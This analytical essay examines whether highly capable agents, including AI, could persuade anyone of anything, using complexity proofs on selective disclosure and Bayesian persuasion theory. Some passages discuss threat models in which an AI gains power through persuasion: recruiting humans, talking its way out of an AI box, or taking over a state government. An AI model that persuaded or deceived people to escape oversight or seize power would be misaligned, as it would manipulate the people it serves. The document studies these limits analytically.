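# Computational limits on persuasion and influence by highly capable agents

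## What it means to treat persuasion as a search problem

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, without force or payment. Artificial intelligence raises the question of whether a machine much cleverer than any human could find words that make people believe or do things they otherwise would not, and how far that power would reach. The answer matters for elections and fraud. It also matters for accounts of how an AI system might take control of events, because a system without a body can act on the physical world only through machines it controls or people it persuades. Many of these accounts treat persuasion as a search, assuming that at least one of all possible messages would work and that an agent with enough computing power will find it.

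In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, which might lead to "some very strange outcomes", as Lee reported in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (2023). By contrast, the economist Bryan Caplan has said that the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not construct ten words that would make him kill himself: "Words don't work that way." Caplan (2017) also called the fear that AI will end the world "fanciful" and bet against it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning of it. Caplan paid $100 at once, and gets back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 2030.

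Altman and Caplan could both be right. Superhuman persuasion means persuading clearly better than the best humans at the same task, and a machine could outsell every salesman without being able to talk a man who wants to live into dying. Persuading better than any human is different from being able to persuade anyone to do anything, and much of the argument about AI persuasion consists of people defending one of these claims against critics of the other.

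### What counts as persuasion

Scholars disagree about what counts as persuasion. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, follows the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe in defining it as a successful and intentional effort to influence another person's mental state through communication, while that person keeps some measure of freedom. McKenna uses the freedom condition to exclude coercion, indoctrination and manipulation, and also excludes tricking someone into a belief. These exclusions make sense in ethics but are awkward when the question is what machines can get people to do. Lies can also influence people, so from here on persuasion includes deception.

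The requirement of intention is also a problem, because it means that O'Keefe's definition excludes accidental persuasion. By October 2025 Altman was more worried about accidental AI persuasion than about a deliberate takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Honesty doesn't settle whether persuasion is manipulative, either. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* describes a persuader who offers only sound arguments for a thesis she has good reason to believe, and still classes her behaviour as manipulation.

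The boundary between persuasion and payment matters more in practice. *My brush with superhuman persuasion* describes a question that its author opened on Manifold, a prediction market that runs on play money. The author promised to try hard to settle it as "no" unless other users talked them into "yes". Users threatened bad ratings, sent cat pictures and wrote daily screeds, but about $4,000 in pledges to charity and a personal appeal from one persistent user tipped the result. In the discussion afterwards, the author asked whether an AI model given $10,000 to bribe someone would be doing the persuading, or whether the cash would. Anyone else with $10,000 could have done the same. Leaving real payments and credible threats out of the definition keeps the focus on what communication itself can do. A promise of money that the persuader doesn't intend to pay still counts, because it is a deception.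 Some people who believe in "superpersuasion" include bribery, blackmail, hypnosis and even drugs, while some who deny it mean only talking, so part of their disagreement is about what the word means.

### Messages, a response function and a target

Suppose a charity wants one particular householder, Anna, to give £50. It has a set *M* of letters it could send. For each letter *m* in the set there is some probability *r(m)* that Anna gives after reading it, and *r* is her response function. The charity also picks a target *t*, say a probability of one half. The search problem is then:

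find a letter *m* in *M* with *r(m)* ≥ *t*, or establish that there is none.

The ceiling is the highest value that *r* takes in the set. If Anna's ceiling is 0.3, no computer will find a letter that reaches 0.5, because no such letter exists. A better searcher gets closer to the ceiling, but it can raise it only by enlarging the set of things it can send, such as by adding a phone call, a video or a visitor.

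Caplan's claim is that even the best ten words would not be persuasive enough, so on his view a search for them would fail even with unlimited computing power. The number of possible sequences is therefore a poor argument for his view. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words there are about 10⁴³ ten-word sequences, and a machine testing a billion billion of them every second would need more than twenty million times the age of the universe to test them all. But nobody writes by going through every string of words, and an intelligent searcher would skip nearly all of them.

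The opposite view, which may be called the solvability assumption, is that a message with the desired effect exists and that a capable enough agent can find and use it. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay about how an AI might gain political power, argues that persuasion becomes an optimisation problem if the agent can simulate the target accurately, try many arguments on the simulation, and keep those that work. Another commenter replies that persuasion is often more than words. The cult leader Charles Manson used drugs and power games, and a sentence from a large, frightening man has a different effect from the same sentence spoken by a small child. In the notation above, *r* depends on the speaker and the setting as well as on the message. This makes the function much harder to learn but, as the second commenter concedes, does not refute the search view.

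The simulation argument depends on the word "accurately". The charity cannot look up *r(m)*, so it needs an evaluation signal, meaning any indication of how good a candidate message is. The signal could be Anna's own response, the responses of people like her, or a model's guess. Testing drafts on Anna works poorly because she can read a first letter only once, and after twenty drafts she is no longer the same reader. A simulated Anna can be tested on any number of drafts, but a search that relies on the simulation will also find letters that exploit its errors and don't work on the real Anna.

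### How researchers measure a change of mind

Since a person either donates or does not, experimenters estimate effects by comparing groups. If 40% of people who got no letter donate and 45% of those who got one do, the letter had an effect of 5 percentage points. Experimenters usually measure opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, where an effect of 5 points means that the average answer moved that far relative to a comparison group. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that frontier AI models had an advantage of about 5 points over elite human debaters and canvassers. An average shift of 5 points could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in ten moved by 50 points and the rest did not move, which is an important difference for someone worried about extreme persuasion.

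Theorists describe belief with probabilities. The prior is the probability that a receiver gives a claim before hearing a message, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that a used car is sound, and the car is then passed by a mechanic who passes 80% of sound cars and 20% of unsound ones. Out of 100 such cars, the mechanic would pass 16 of the 20 sound ones and 16 of the 80 unsound ones, so the posterior is 16 in 32, or 50%. If the buyer instead hears from a dealer who praises every car, praise is equally likely whether or not the car is sound, so a buyer who knows this stays at 20% however eloquent the praise. Real buyers are less careful, so the dealer can still sway them somewhat.

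### What computer scientists mean by a hard problem

Complexity theory measures the difficulty of a search problem by how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the input. Suppose the charity has *n* true facts it could mention, and a letter is a choice of which to include. There are 2ⁿ possible letters, which is about a million for 20 facts and about 10¹⁸ for 60.

Whether those numbers matter depends on how the facts combine. If each fact helps or hurts by a fixed amount, whatever else is in the letter, the charity can go through the list once and keep the helpful ones, which takes *n* steps. The problem is harder if each fact is worth one point but certain pairs clash, such as the charity's empty bank account and its handsome new headquarters, and including both facts in a clashing pair costs two points. The best letter is then the largest set of facts with no clashes. Finding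 it is called the maximum independent set problem, and no known method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

Checking a finished letter is still easy, because anybody can count the facts and look for clashes. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed "yes" can be checked quickly in this way, such as whether a clash-free letter with at least 30 facts exists. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Choosing the facts for Anna's letter is NP-hard, and theorists have proved the same kind of result for a formal model of a speaker deciding which facts to tell.

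NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, every fast method fails on some inputs. The inputs that arise in practice may be easier, and software often solves independent-set problems with a hundred items in moments, even though those items have 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets. A persuader also seldom needs the best possible letter. For some NP-hard problems, a nearly optimal answer is easy to find, but for others, including independent set, even a rough approximation is NP-hard in the worst case. However, the theory may understate the persuader's difficulty because it treats checking a candidate letter as easy. With a real Anna, checking may be the hardest part.

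### Four conditions

The claim that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything packs several claims together. For a given receiver and a given outcome, four things have to be true:

1. An effective message exists.
2. The persuader can find it.
3. It reaches the receiver, and the receiver pays attention.
4. Its effect lasts, against whatever opposition there is, until it matters.

Suppose a persuader writes to Anna to get her to vote against a new reservoir. If her farm will fail without the water, there may be no letter that would change her mind, and the first condition fails however good the persuader's search and delivery are. Or such a letter may exist because the contractor once cheated her father. Mentioning this would change her mind at once, but her family never wrote the story down and nothing the persuader can read points to it. Even if the persuader learns of the feud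 and writes the letter, Anna may throw it away unopened. Or she may read it and change her mind, then hear from a neighbour before the vote that the contractor has since changed owners, and vote for the reservoir after all.

Attention is easy to overlook because people in experiments have agreed to give it. When one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections sent voters AI chatbots by text message, only 1.7% of them replied, according to Tadepalli. On opposition, *My brush with superhuman persuasion* suggests that persuasion is "thermostatic", meaning that the harder one side pushes, the harder the other pushes back. A commenter objected that peer pressure works the opposite way, since each person who joins in makes the next more likely to. Both patterns occur, and which one dominates probably depends on whether anyone has a stake in resisting.

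A persuader can change any of the four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Three AI Pills*, complains that sceptics appeal to context as though a highly capable AI could not arrange a favourable one. If the job needs a human presence, the AI can recruit someone, or at worst feed lines to a person through an earpiece. This is a fair point against anyone who imagines a single cold message in a text box. But using a human adds steps, since the AI must first persuade that person to help.

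The conditions are much harder to meet if a persuader must be able to persuade anyone than if it only needs to persuade someone. If each condition holds 80% of the time, given the ones before it, all four hold about 41% of the time. That is far from power over everybody, though it would be an astonishing success rate for a fraudster. A persuader that needs only one success, with a one-in-a-thousand chance per person and 5,000 independent attempts, has a better than 99% chance of getting it. Independence is the weakest assumption in this calculation, because some of the 5,000 people who receive a strange request will report it, and the rest will then hear a warning.

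### From salesman to puppeteer

People who say that AI will be "superpersuasive" mean very different levels of persuasive ability. The lowest is that of an ordinary salesman, who can sell a car to someone who came in to buy one. Champion debaters and professional canvassers do better, mostly by shifting loosely held opinions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, summarises evidence that AI systems have already passed that level in text conversations about policy and charitable giving.

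The charismatic leader is much further up, and can get followers to give their lives to a cause they would never have chosen. This works only on some followers, in some places and times, and it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from the leader rather than from a public already looking for one. A persuader would surpass any known human if it did this to millions at once with a separate approach for each, or if it could reliably bring individuals to act far out of character by means they did not understand. The highest level is arbitrary behavioural control, in which some message could make any person do anything the body is capable of. Caplan's remark is about this level, but Altman's forecast could come true without it.

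Evidence for one level of persuasion is not evidence for the next. Moving the average opinion on a tax policy by a few points is little evidence that anyone could be persuaded to leave their family for a cause. Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, in which a human playing a captive AI talked some volunteers into releasing it, is at most evidence about unusually persuasive humans. There is still a serious argument that AI will reach at least some of the higher levels. Different people are swayed by different persuaders, so a system that combined the skills of every successful preacher, politician and con artist, and picked the right ones for each listener, would sway more people than any of them could alone. It is uncertain whether those skills can be combined, because some may depend on the persuader's face, reputation or historical moment.

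Mowshowitz warns against the reverse error of assuming that humans are already close to an upper bound because one exists. He discusses whether a superpersuasive AI could get a high-speed railway built between San Francisco and Los Angeles for under $50 billion within ten years, using existing construction methods. The policy writer Dean Ball says no, while Mowshowitz says essentially yes, though the AI would end up taking over at least the government of California in the process. Their disagreement is about institutions and opponents, and it would remain even if they agreed on exactly how well the AI could talk.

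The usual argument that arbitrary control is possible starts from the brain. If a body can perform an action, some state of the brain must produce it, so the persuader needs only to bring that state about. Experimenters have triggered and suppressed seizures in rats by activating chosen neurons with light. But they first had to make those neurons sensitive to light and then shine it on the exposed brain, and causing a seizure takes far less precise control than making someone walk across a room and pick something up. A closer analogy is the adversarial example, an innocuous-looking input that makes an artificial neural network give an output the attacker chose. An attacker who builds one directly typically has a copy of the network's internal parameters and can run the network as often as needed. A persuader facing a stranger has no such copy of the stranger's brain, can't run it repeatedly,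 and has to work through the stranger's eyes and ears.

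## Complexity proofs about choosing which facts to tell

A persuader who tells only the truth can still choose which facts to tell. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) formalizes this choice and sets out to prove that it is NP-hard. The proof contained an error, but another researcher has since repaired it, so the theorem stands. The theorem concerns whether a persuader can find an effective message when one exists, and it limits real persuaders much less than the paper's title suggests.

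### The problem

The model starts with a list of possible worlds, each with the probability that the receiver gives it. There is also a list of true facts, a focal claim that the persuader wants the receiver to believe, and a threshold *p* between 0 and 1. Each fact is a set of worlds, namely those in which it holds, so telling the receiver a fact strikes out all the others. Her posterior for the claim is then

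(probability of the surviving worlds where the claim is true) ÷ (probability of all the surviving worlds).

The problem is to decide whether any subset of the facts brings this posterior up to *p* or higher.

Suppose the charity that wants £50 from Anna needs her to believe that it is well run, and she thinks it is equally likely to be any of six kinds. Three kinds are well run. One has savings but no audit, one has savings and a clean audit, and one has a clean audit but almost no savings, because it spends donations as they arrive. The other three are badly run. One has a clean audit and savings, but only because it hoards its money, and the other two, one careless and one crooked, have neither.

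Anna's prior that the charity is well run is 1/2. If the charity tells her only about its clean audit, two well-run kinds of charity and one badly run kind remain possible, and her posterior is 2/3. If it tells her only that its account is almost empty, one well-run kind and two badly run kinds remain, and her posterior is 1/3. If it tells her both, only the well-run kind that spends its donations remains, and she is certain that the charity is well run. The almost empty account therefore lowers her belief on its own but raises it when she also knows about the audit. Wojtowicz's argument centres on this interaction. Each new fact changes what all the others imply, so a persuader can't simply judge them one at a time.

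Anyone with the list of worlds can check a finished selection by striking out the excluded worlds, adding up two sets of probabilities and dividing. The work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the lists, so the problem is in NP. Finding a good selection may be much harder than checking one. Wojtowicz proved that the problem is also NP-hard, which makes it NP-complete.

### What the gap between finding and checking might explain

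Wojtowicz uses this gap to explain why persuasion is expensive. The paper cites a 1995 estimate that a quarter of GDP is persuasion, and argues that law, advertising and public relations employ so many skilled people because persuasive messages are hard to find. Wojtowicz also uses it to explain why people accept arguments they didn't think of, even when all the information is public. An argument that takes weeks to find may take minutes to follow, so it makes sense to let somebody else find it.

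The difficulty of choosing facts is a doubtful explanation for what lawyers charge. A lawyer with twenty usable facts has only about a million possible selections, and an ordinary computer could check them all in seconds, given the possible worlds and their probabilities. If choosing from a known list were the expensive part of the work, lawyers would have handed it to computers decades ago. The expense more likely comes from finding the facts and predicting how a judge will respond to them, both of which the model takes as given.

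The account of why people accept other people's arguments is more plausible, but it relies only on the ordinary observation that thinking of an argument takes effort. It also depends on what the receiver checks. Anna can check that the facts in the letter support the claim, but not whether the omitted facts would undermine it. The charity that hoards its money can truthfully report its clean audit and leave her estimate at 2/3, but if it also told her about its savings, her estimate would return to 1/2.

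In this model, Anna never asks why the letter doesn't mention savings. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) calls the belief she ends up with a "naive belief", meaning the belief of someone who assumes that the sender has disclosed everything. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) notes that economists who study disclosure more often assume a receiver who is suspicious of silence.

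Judging a message skeptically also takes computation. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers a decision maker who knows exactly how a message is produced but has no table giving the probability of each message in each state of the world. For example, an investor may understand how a firm's condition, its managers' choices and its auditors together produce a set of accounts, but not know how likely these particular accounts would be if the firm were failing. Assuming P ≠ PP, which is a weaker assumption than P ≠ NP, Liu proves that no fast method always picks the best action in such cases, unless one action is best in every state and the decision maker can ignore the message. The result holds even if only two messages are possible.

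Finding even a roughly optimal action remains hard if the receiver's method must do well after every message. If the method may fail on a few unlikely messages, and there aren't too many possible messages, random sampling works. So a receiver who takes the facts at face value can easily adopt someone else's argument, but one who tries to allow for the sender's motives may face a hard problem.

### The error in the original proof

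The usual way to prove a problem NP-hard is a reduction, a fast procedure that turns every case of a known NP-complete problem into a case of the new one, so that a fast method for the new problem would also solve the old one (*Many (most?) column subset selection criteria are NP hard*, 2025). Wojtowicz starts from exact cover. The problem is to decide, given a set *S* and some of its subsets, whether one can pick subsets that together contain every element of *S* exactly once.

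Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, found that the proof uses the wrong condition for an exact cover. No two of the chosen subsets may overlap, but the original reduction guarantees only that no element lies in all of them. For example, no element is in all three of the subsets {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}, yet every pair overlaps, and no choice among them covers {1,2,3} exactly. The original reduction turns this case into a persuasion problem whose answer is "yes", although the answer to the exact cover problem is "no".

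The reduction also sets the threshold at 1, so the persuader must make the receiver certain of the claim, which is an easy problem. Another true fact can rule out possible worlds but never the actual one, so a receiver who is already certain of the claim stays certain whatever other facts she hears. If any selection of facts makes her certain, telling her all of them does too, and the persuader has only that one selection to check. True facts also can never make a receiver certain of something false if she initially gave the actual world some probability, because they never rule that world out.

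This argument fails when the persuader is aiming for a level of belief short of certainty. Another true fact may rule out a larger share of the worlds where the claim is true than of the worlds where it is false, in which case the persuader does better to withhold it.

### The corrected proof

Grastien's new reduction also starts from exact cover. Let *S* have *n* elements, let the subsets be A₁ to Aₖ, and let *m* be the sum of their sizes. The matching persuasion problem has these worlds:

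- W, where the claim is true and which no fact excludes.
- X, where the claim is false and which no fact excludes.
- One Y world for each pairing of a subset with one of its elements, so *m* in all. The claim is true in all of them.
- One Z world for each element of *S*, so *n* in all. The claim is false in all of them.

There is one fact Fᵢ for each subset Aᵢ. It excludes the Z world of every element in Aᵢ, which helps the persuader, and also every Y world that pairs Aᵢ with an element, which hurts. W and X each have probability 1/3. Each Y world has probability *y* = 1/(3*m*(1+2*n*)), and each Z world has probability 2*my*, so a single Z world outweighs all the Y worlds together. The threshold is the posterior that results when no Z worlds and exactly *m* − *n* Y worlds survive:

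(1/3 + (*m*−*n*)*y*) ÷ (2/3 + (*m*−*n*)*y*).

The threshold is never below 1/2. If even one Z world remains, the worlds where the claim is false weigh at least 1/3 + 2*my*, while those where it is true weigh at most 1/3 + *my*, so the posterior is below 1/2. A successful selection must therefore exclude every Z world, so the matching subsets cover all of *S*. Covering an element eliminates at least one Y world, so at most *m* − *n* of them remain. The posterior rises with each remaining Y world and reaches the threshold only if exactly *m* − *n* remain. The selection must therefore eliminate exactly one Y world per element, which means that no element lies in two of the chosen subsets and that they form an exact cover.

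Grastien proves only this direction, but a reduction also needs the converse. If an exact cover exists, telling the matching facts rules out every Z world, because every element is covered. It also rules out exactly *n* Y worlds, because each element is covered only once. The posterior therefore equals the threshold.

As a small example of the proof, let *S* = {1,2,3}, with A₁ = {1,2}, A₂ = {3} and A₃ = {2,3}, so *n* is 3 and *m* is 5. In units of 1/105, W and X each have weight 35, each of the five Y worlds has weight 1, and each of the three Z worlds has weight 10. The threshold is 37/72, and there are eight possible selections.

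| Facts told | Y worlds left | Z worlds left | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 40/105 = 38.1% |
| F₁ | 3 | 1 | 38/83 = 45.8% |
| F₂ | 4 | 2 | 39/94 = 41.5% |
| F₃ | 3 | 1 | 38/83 = 45.8% |
| F₁ and F₂ | 2 | 0 | 37/72 = 51.4% |
| F₁ and F₃ | 1 | 0 | 36/71 = 50.7% |
| F₂ and F₃ | 2 | 1 | 37/82 = 45.1% |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 35/70 = 50.0% |

Only F₁ and F₂ together reach the threshold, and A₁ and A₂ are the only exact cover. F₁ and F₃ together also exclude every Z world, but they cover element 2 twice and exclude an extra Y world. A persuader who always added the fact that helped most could start with F₃, add F₁, see that adding F₂ would make things worse, and stop at 50.7%.

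The maximum here is 51.4%, whether the persuader is honest or misleading. Only W and X are compatible with all the facts, so one of them is the actual world. The claim is true in W and false in X, but the persuader faces the same search in both cases.

### How much the search is worth

In the table, a persuader who tells everything, without any searching, gets 50%, and the best possible is 51.4%. The gap is small in every case that Grastien's reduction produces. Telling everything always leaves only W and X, which makes the posterior exactly 1/2, and the best posterior exceeds 1/2 by less than 1/(4(1+2*n*)). With 100 elements, that is about an eighth of a percentage point. The theorem shows that the last bit of persuasion can be hard to get, but in these cases it is too small to matter to most persuaders.

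Some other cases are hard even to approximate. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) strengthens an earlier result about learning rules from labelled examples. Each example has a list of yes-or-no features and a positive or negative label. A conjunction is a rule such as "has a garden and is not on a main road", and it fits an example if it is true of a positive one or false of a negative one. The earlier result is that, for any small ε, it is NP-hard to distinguish data in which some conjunction fits a share 1−ε of the examples from data in which no conjunction fits more than 1/2+ε.

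Their subject is machine learning, but a short translation applies the result to persuasion. Each example becomes a world, and the claim is true in the positive ones. Each feature gets two facts, one that excludes the examples without the feature and one that excludes the examples with it. Telling a set of facts then leaves exactly the examples that satisfy the matching conjunction. The translation also adds a world of weight 2ε where the claim is false and which no fact excludes. The labels must be split almost evenly, since otherwise a rule that always gives the same answer would fit more than 1/2+ε of the examples.

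If some conjunction fits nearly all the examples, the matching facts raise the posterior to at least 1−6ε, and if none fits more than 1/2+ε, no selection raises the posterior above 1/2. With ε at 0.01, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee raising the receiver's belief above 50%, even when some selection would raise it to 94%. Telling the receiver every fact rules out every world except the extra one, which makes her certain that the claim is false.

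The general problem is therefore hard to solve even approximately. But the proof relies on data that an adversary has arranged to be as difficult as possible. Feldman and colleagues point out that efficient methods for learning conjunctions exist when errors in the labels are random. The facts about a charity or a defendant come from real events, so they are unlikely to often have the worst-case structure used in the proof.

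Wojtowicz also concedes that it can be easy to "cherry-pick". Suppose that each fact is a measurement with bell-curve noise, and that the persuader wants the receiver to believe that the true average is above zero. For any given number of measurements, the best selection is the highest ones, so a persuader with 1,000 measurements can sort them and compare only 1,000 reports out of about 10³⁰¹ possible selections. Wojtowicz also says that the computation needed for persuasion can grow exponentially with the number of facts in the worst case. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from NP-hardness. If P ≠ NP, the computation must outgrow every fixed power of the number of facts, but some functions that do so grow far more slowly than an exponential.

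Small changes to the model can also make a hard problem easy. Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, study a sender who commits in advance to what evidence she will show in each of *n* possible states. The receiver knows this plan and will accept or reject a proposal, and the sender wants to make acceptance as likely as possible. For any small ε, unless P = NP, no fast method always comes within a factor of *n*^(1−ε) of the best plan, which would be a very weak guarantee. But if there is one message that she can send in every state, a fast method finds the best plan exactly. Most real persuaders have such a message, because they can stay silent. Wojtowicz's closest predecessor, *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015), by Shaddin Dughmi and Haifeng Xu, proves a hardness result for one version of a model in which the sender designs what the receiver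 will learn.

### Too many worlds to list

Checking a selection of facts is easy only relative to the size of the input, which includes the full list of worlds. Sixty independent yes-or-no questions about a charity give about 10¹⁸ worlds, too many to write down. A persuader would need a more compact description of what Anna believes, and with such a description even checking a selection becomes hard in theory.

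Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, study how hard it is to explain why a neural network classified a particular input as it did. An explanation here is a small set of the input's features that, if held fixed while the others vary at random, preserves the network's answer with at least a given probability. If the features are true facts and the network's answer is the claim, the problem is that of a persuader looking for a short message that convinces. It is complete for NP^PP, a class that is at least as hard as NP and probably much harder. The problem is hard because there are many candidate sets and because judging any one of them requires computing a probability over exponentially many cases, as *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) explains for a related problem.

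In practice, sampling removes most of the difficulty of checking. A persuader can draw a few thousand random worlds in which the chosen facts hold and count how often the claim is true. This estimate is unreliable only when the probability is very close to the threshold, and a persuader will rarely care whether Anna's confidence ends up at 69.9% or 70.1%.

Sampling doesn't remove the difficulty of finding a small set of facts that is sufficient to persuade. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method comes reasonably close to the smallest sufficient set in every case, even when sets that narrowly miss the threshold are acceptable. A persuader in their problem could always convince the receiver by telling every fact, because the claim is true and the facts together settle it. Brevity is also the hard part at threshold 1 in Wojtowicz's model. Deciding whether certainty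 is possible is easy, but finding the fewest facts that exclude every contrary world is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

Brevity probably matters more to real persuaders than the exact threshold does, because people skim. But a very short message also makes the search easier. If Anna will read only three facts out of sixty, there are just 34,220 possible letters. The search is difficult when the receiver will take in a few dozen facts out of several hundred and the facts interact in ways that no simple rule captures. This may be true of a long trial, but not of a text message asking for a donation.

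### The comparison with mathematical proof

Wojtowicz likens persuasion to proving theorems, which is also NP-complete when the task is to decide whether a statement has a proof of at most a given number of symbols. A fast method for choosing facts would therefore also give a fast method for finding proofs within that limit, and vice versa. The limit is necessary because no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof of any length.

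Worst-case hardness has not kept AI systems from finding useful answers in mathematics, where they found many major proofs in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the conjecture as simple to explain and mathematically deep. A few months later, the company published solutions to ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), each solution cost less than $2,000 in computing at the company's prices, but OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

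None of this contradicts the theory, since NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. For the same reason, a proof that choosing which facts to tell is NP-hard gives very little protection against a capable persuader.

A better reason to doubt that AI will advance as fast in persuasion as in mathematics is that mathematicians can test a finished proof exactly and with little effort. Many of them write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, stresses that the checking rests on a small trusted core and that others can check the proofs independently. One commercial system, AxiomProver, translates a problem into Lean and then develops a proof there (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). Such a system can make thousands of bad attempts and discard them, losing only computing time.

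A machine-checked proof is also unusually persuasive. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust, because nobody can verify everything, but they can build on a machine-checked result no matter who wrote it. Few other receivers can test claims this way, and few other claims would pass such a test.

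Even in mathematics, the test covers only part of the job. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the checker guarantees that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person has to judge whether that statement is the conjecture in the paper's title. If that judgment is wrong, the proof is valid but proves a different statement. A persuader who works from a simulated Anna has a much worse version of this problem. A mathematician can compare the Lean statement with the conjecture, but nobody has a written copy of the real Anna's beliefs to compare with the simulation.

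## Limits that hold however much computing power the persuader has

A persuader with unlimited computing power could solve every search problem in the last section and still have no message that works. A receiver who knows how the persuader chooses what to say can allow for it, and this limits persuasion in a way that no amount of search can overcome. Two bodies of theory describe this limit. In Bayesian persuasion, from economics, the persuader designs the evidence and the receiver draws the right conclusions from it. Interactive proofs, from computer science, cover the case where the receiver designs a test for the persuader.

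### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if she thinks the defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question. The judge knows what he chose, and he must by law report the full result.

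The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the guilty 30% of defendants if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge then puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50% for each of these 60 defendants, so she convicts them all, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

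No investigation can lead the judge to convict more than 60 of the 100 defendants. Only 30 are guilty, and at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty, or she would be convicting people she thought were probably innocent.

The general version holds because the receiver's posterior, averaged over all the results she might see, must equal her prior. If she expected the evidence to make her more confident on average, she should already be more confident. Suppose her prior is *p* and her posterior reaches a threshold *t* with probability *q*. Posteriors are never negative, so their average is at least *qt*. This average is *p*, so *q* ≤ *p*/*t*, which for the judge is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

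The same reasoning limits how often a persuader can get a false claim accepted. A judge who requires 90% confidence convicts at least nine guilty people for each innocent one. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, she therefore convicts at most 3.3 of the 70 innocent ones.

| Confidence the judge requires | Highest conviction rate, all defendants | Highest conviction rate, innocent defendants |
|---|---|---|
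| 50% | 60% | 42.9% |
| 70% | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 90% | 33.3% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 30.3% | 0.4% |

The limit is lowest when the receiver starts out doubtful and would need to be nearly certain before acting, as most people would before doing something ruinous. If Anna's prior for a claim is 1% and she would act only at 90%, the chance of getting her to act is at most about 1.1%. A longer conversation doesn't raise this limit, because everything the persuader says up to the moment when Anna first reaches 90% counts as one long message.

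The receiver may gain nothing even when the persuader stays under the ceiling. The judge would be right about 70% of defendants if she acquitted everyone, and she is still right about 70% after the prosecutor's investigation. The prosecutor gives her real information but keeps all the benefit. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that a car salesman might likewise tell some customers that a car is wrong for them, because this makes him more credible to the rest.

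### When the prosecutor can lie

The prosecutor gets his 60% because he commits to an investigation in advance and cannot hide or alter the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to real commitments like this, such as the registration of medical trials before the first patient enrols and the rule that American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused.

Suppose the prosecutor learns privately whether the defendant is guilty and can say whatever he likes. If the judge convicted whenever he said "guilty", he would say it every time, so she ignores the word and acquits everyone. Economists call messages that are free to send and impossible to verify "cheap talk", and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard analysis in 1982.

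Cheap talk can convey something if the two sides' interests partly agree. Suppose a fundraiser knows how much Anna would give if she were fully informed, and wants her to give £10 more than that. Anna knows only that the figure is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. She can't believe an exact figure, because he would inflate it, but she can believe him if he says only whether it is above or below £30. If he says below, she gives the average for that range, £15, and if he says above, she gives £65. He never gains by lying, because when the figure is £30 he wants £40, which is midway between £15 and £65, so he prefers £15 for any lower figure and £65 for any higher one. In Crawford and Sobel's model no finer message would be credible, and if he wanted £25 extra or more, she couldn't believe anything he said. A cleverer fundraiser would face the same limit, because it comes from the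 difference between what he wants and what she wants.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers the cases in between, where an institution follows its announced rule with some probability and otherwise releases whatever message its leader prefers. In the courtroom, a laboratory might sometimes follow its official procedure and sometimes report that everyone is guilty. If it follows the procedure at least 4/7 of the time, the prosecutor can still get convictions in 60% of cases by making the procedure strict enough to offset the corrupt reports. Just below 4/7, even a perfect procedure can't offset them and the judge stops convicting, so a small loss of credibility can leave a persuader with no influence.

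Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader can gain no more than one who can commit, whatever the rules of communication. So even a prosecutor who lies cannot win convictions more than 60% of the time, provided the judge reasons correctly about him.

### When the receiver ignores omissions

A persuader who must tell the truth but can leave things out gets past the ceiling if the receiver doesn't allow for omissions. In the last section, Anna thought that a charity was equally likely to be any of six kinds, three of them well run. Suppose each kind tells her whichever true facts about its audit and savings make it look best, and she takes them at face value. Two of the well-run kinds make her certain that they are well run. The two kinds with both a clean audit and savings, one well run and one not, mention only one of these facts and leave her at 2/3. The last two have neither, so they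 say nothing and leave her at 1/2. Her average posterior is 72%, above her prior of 50%.

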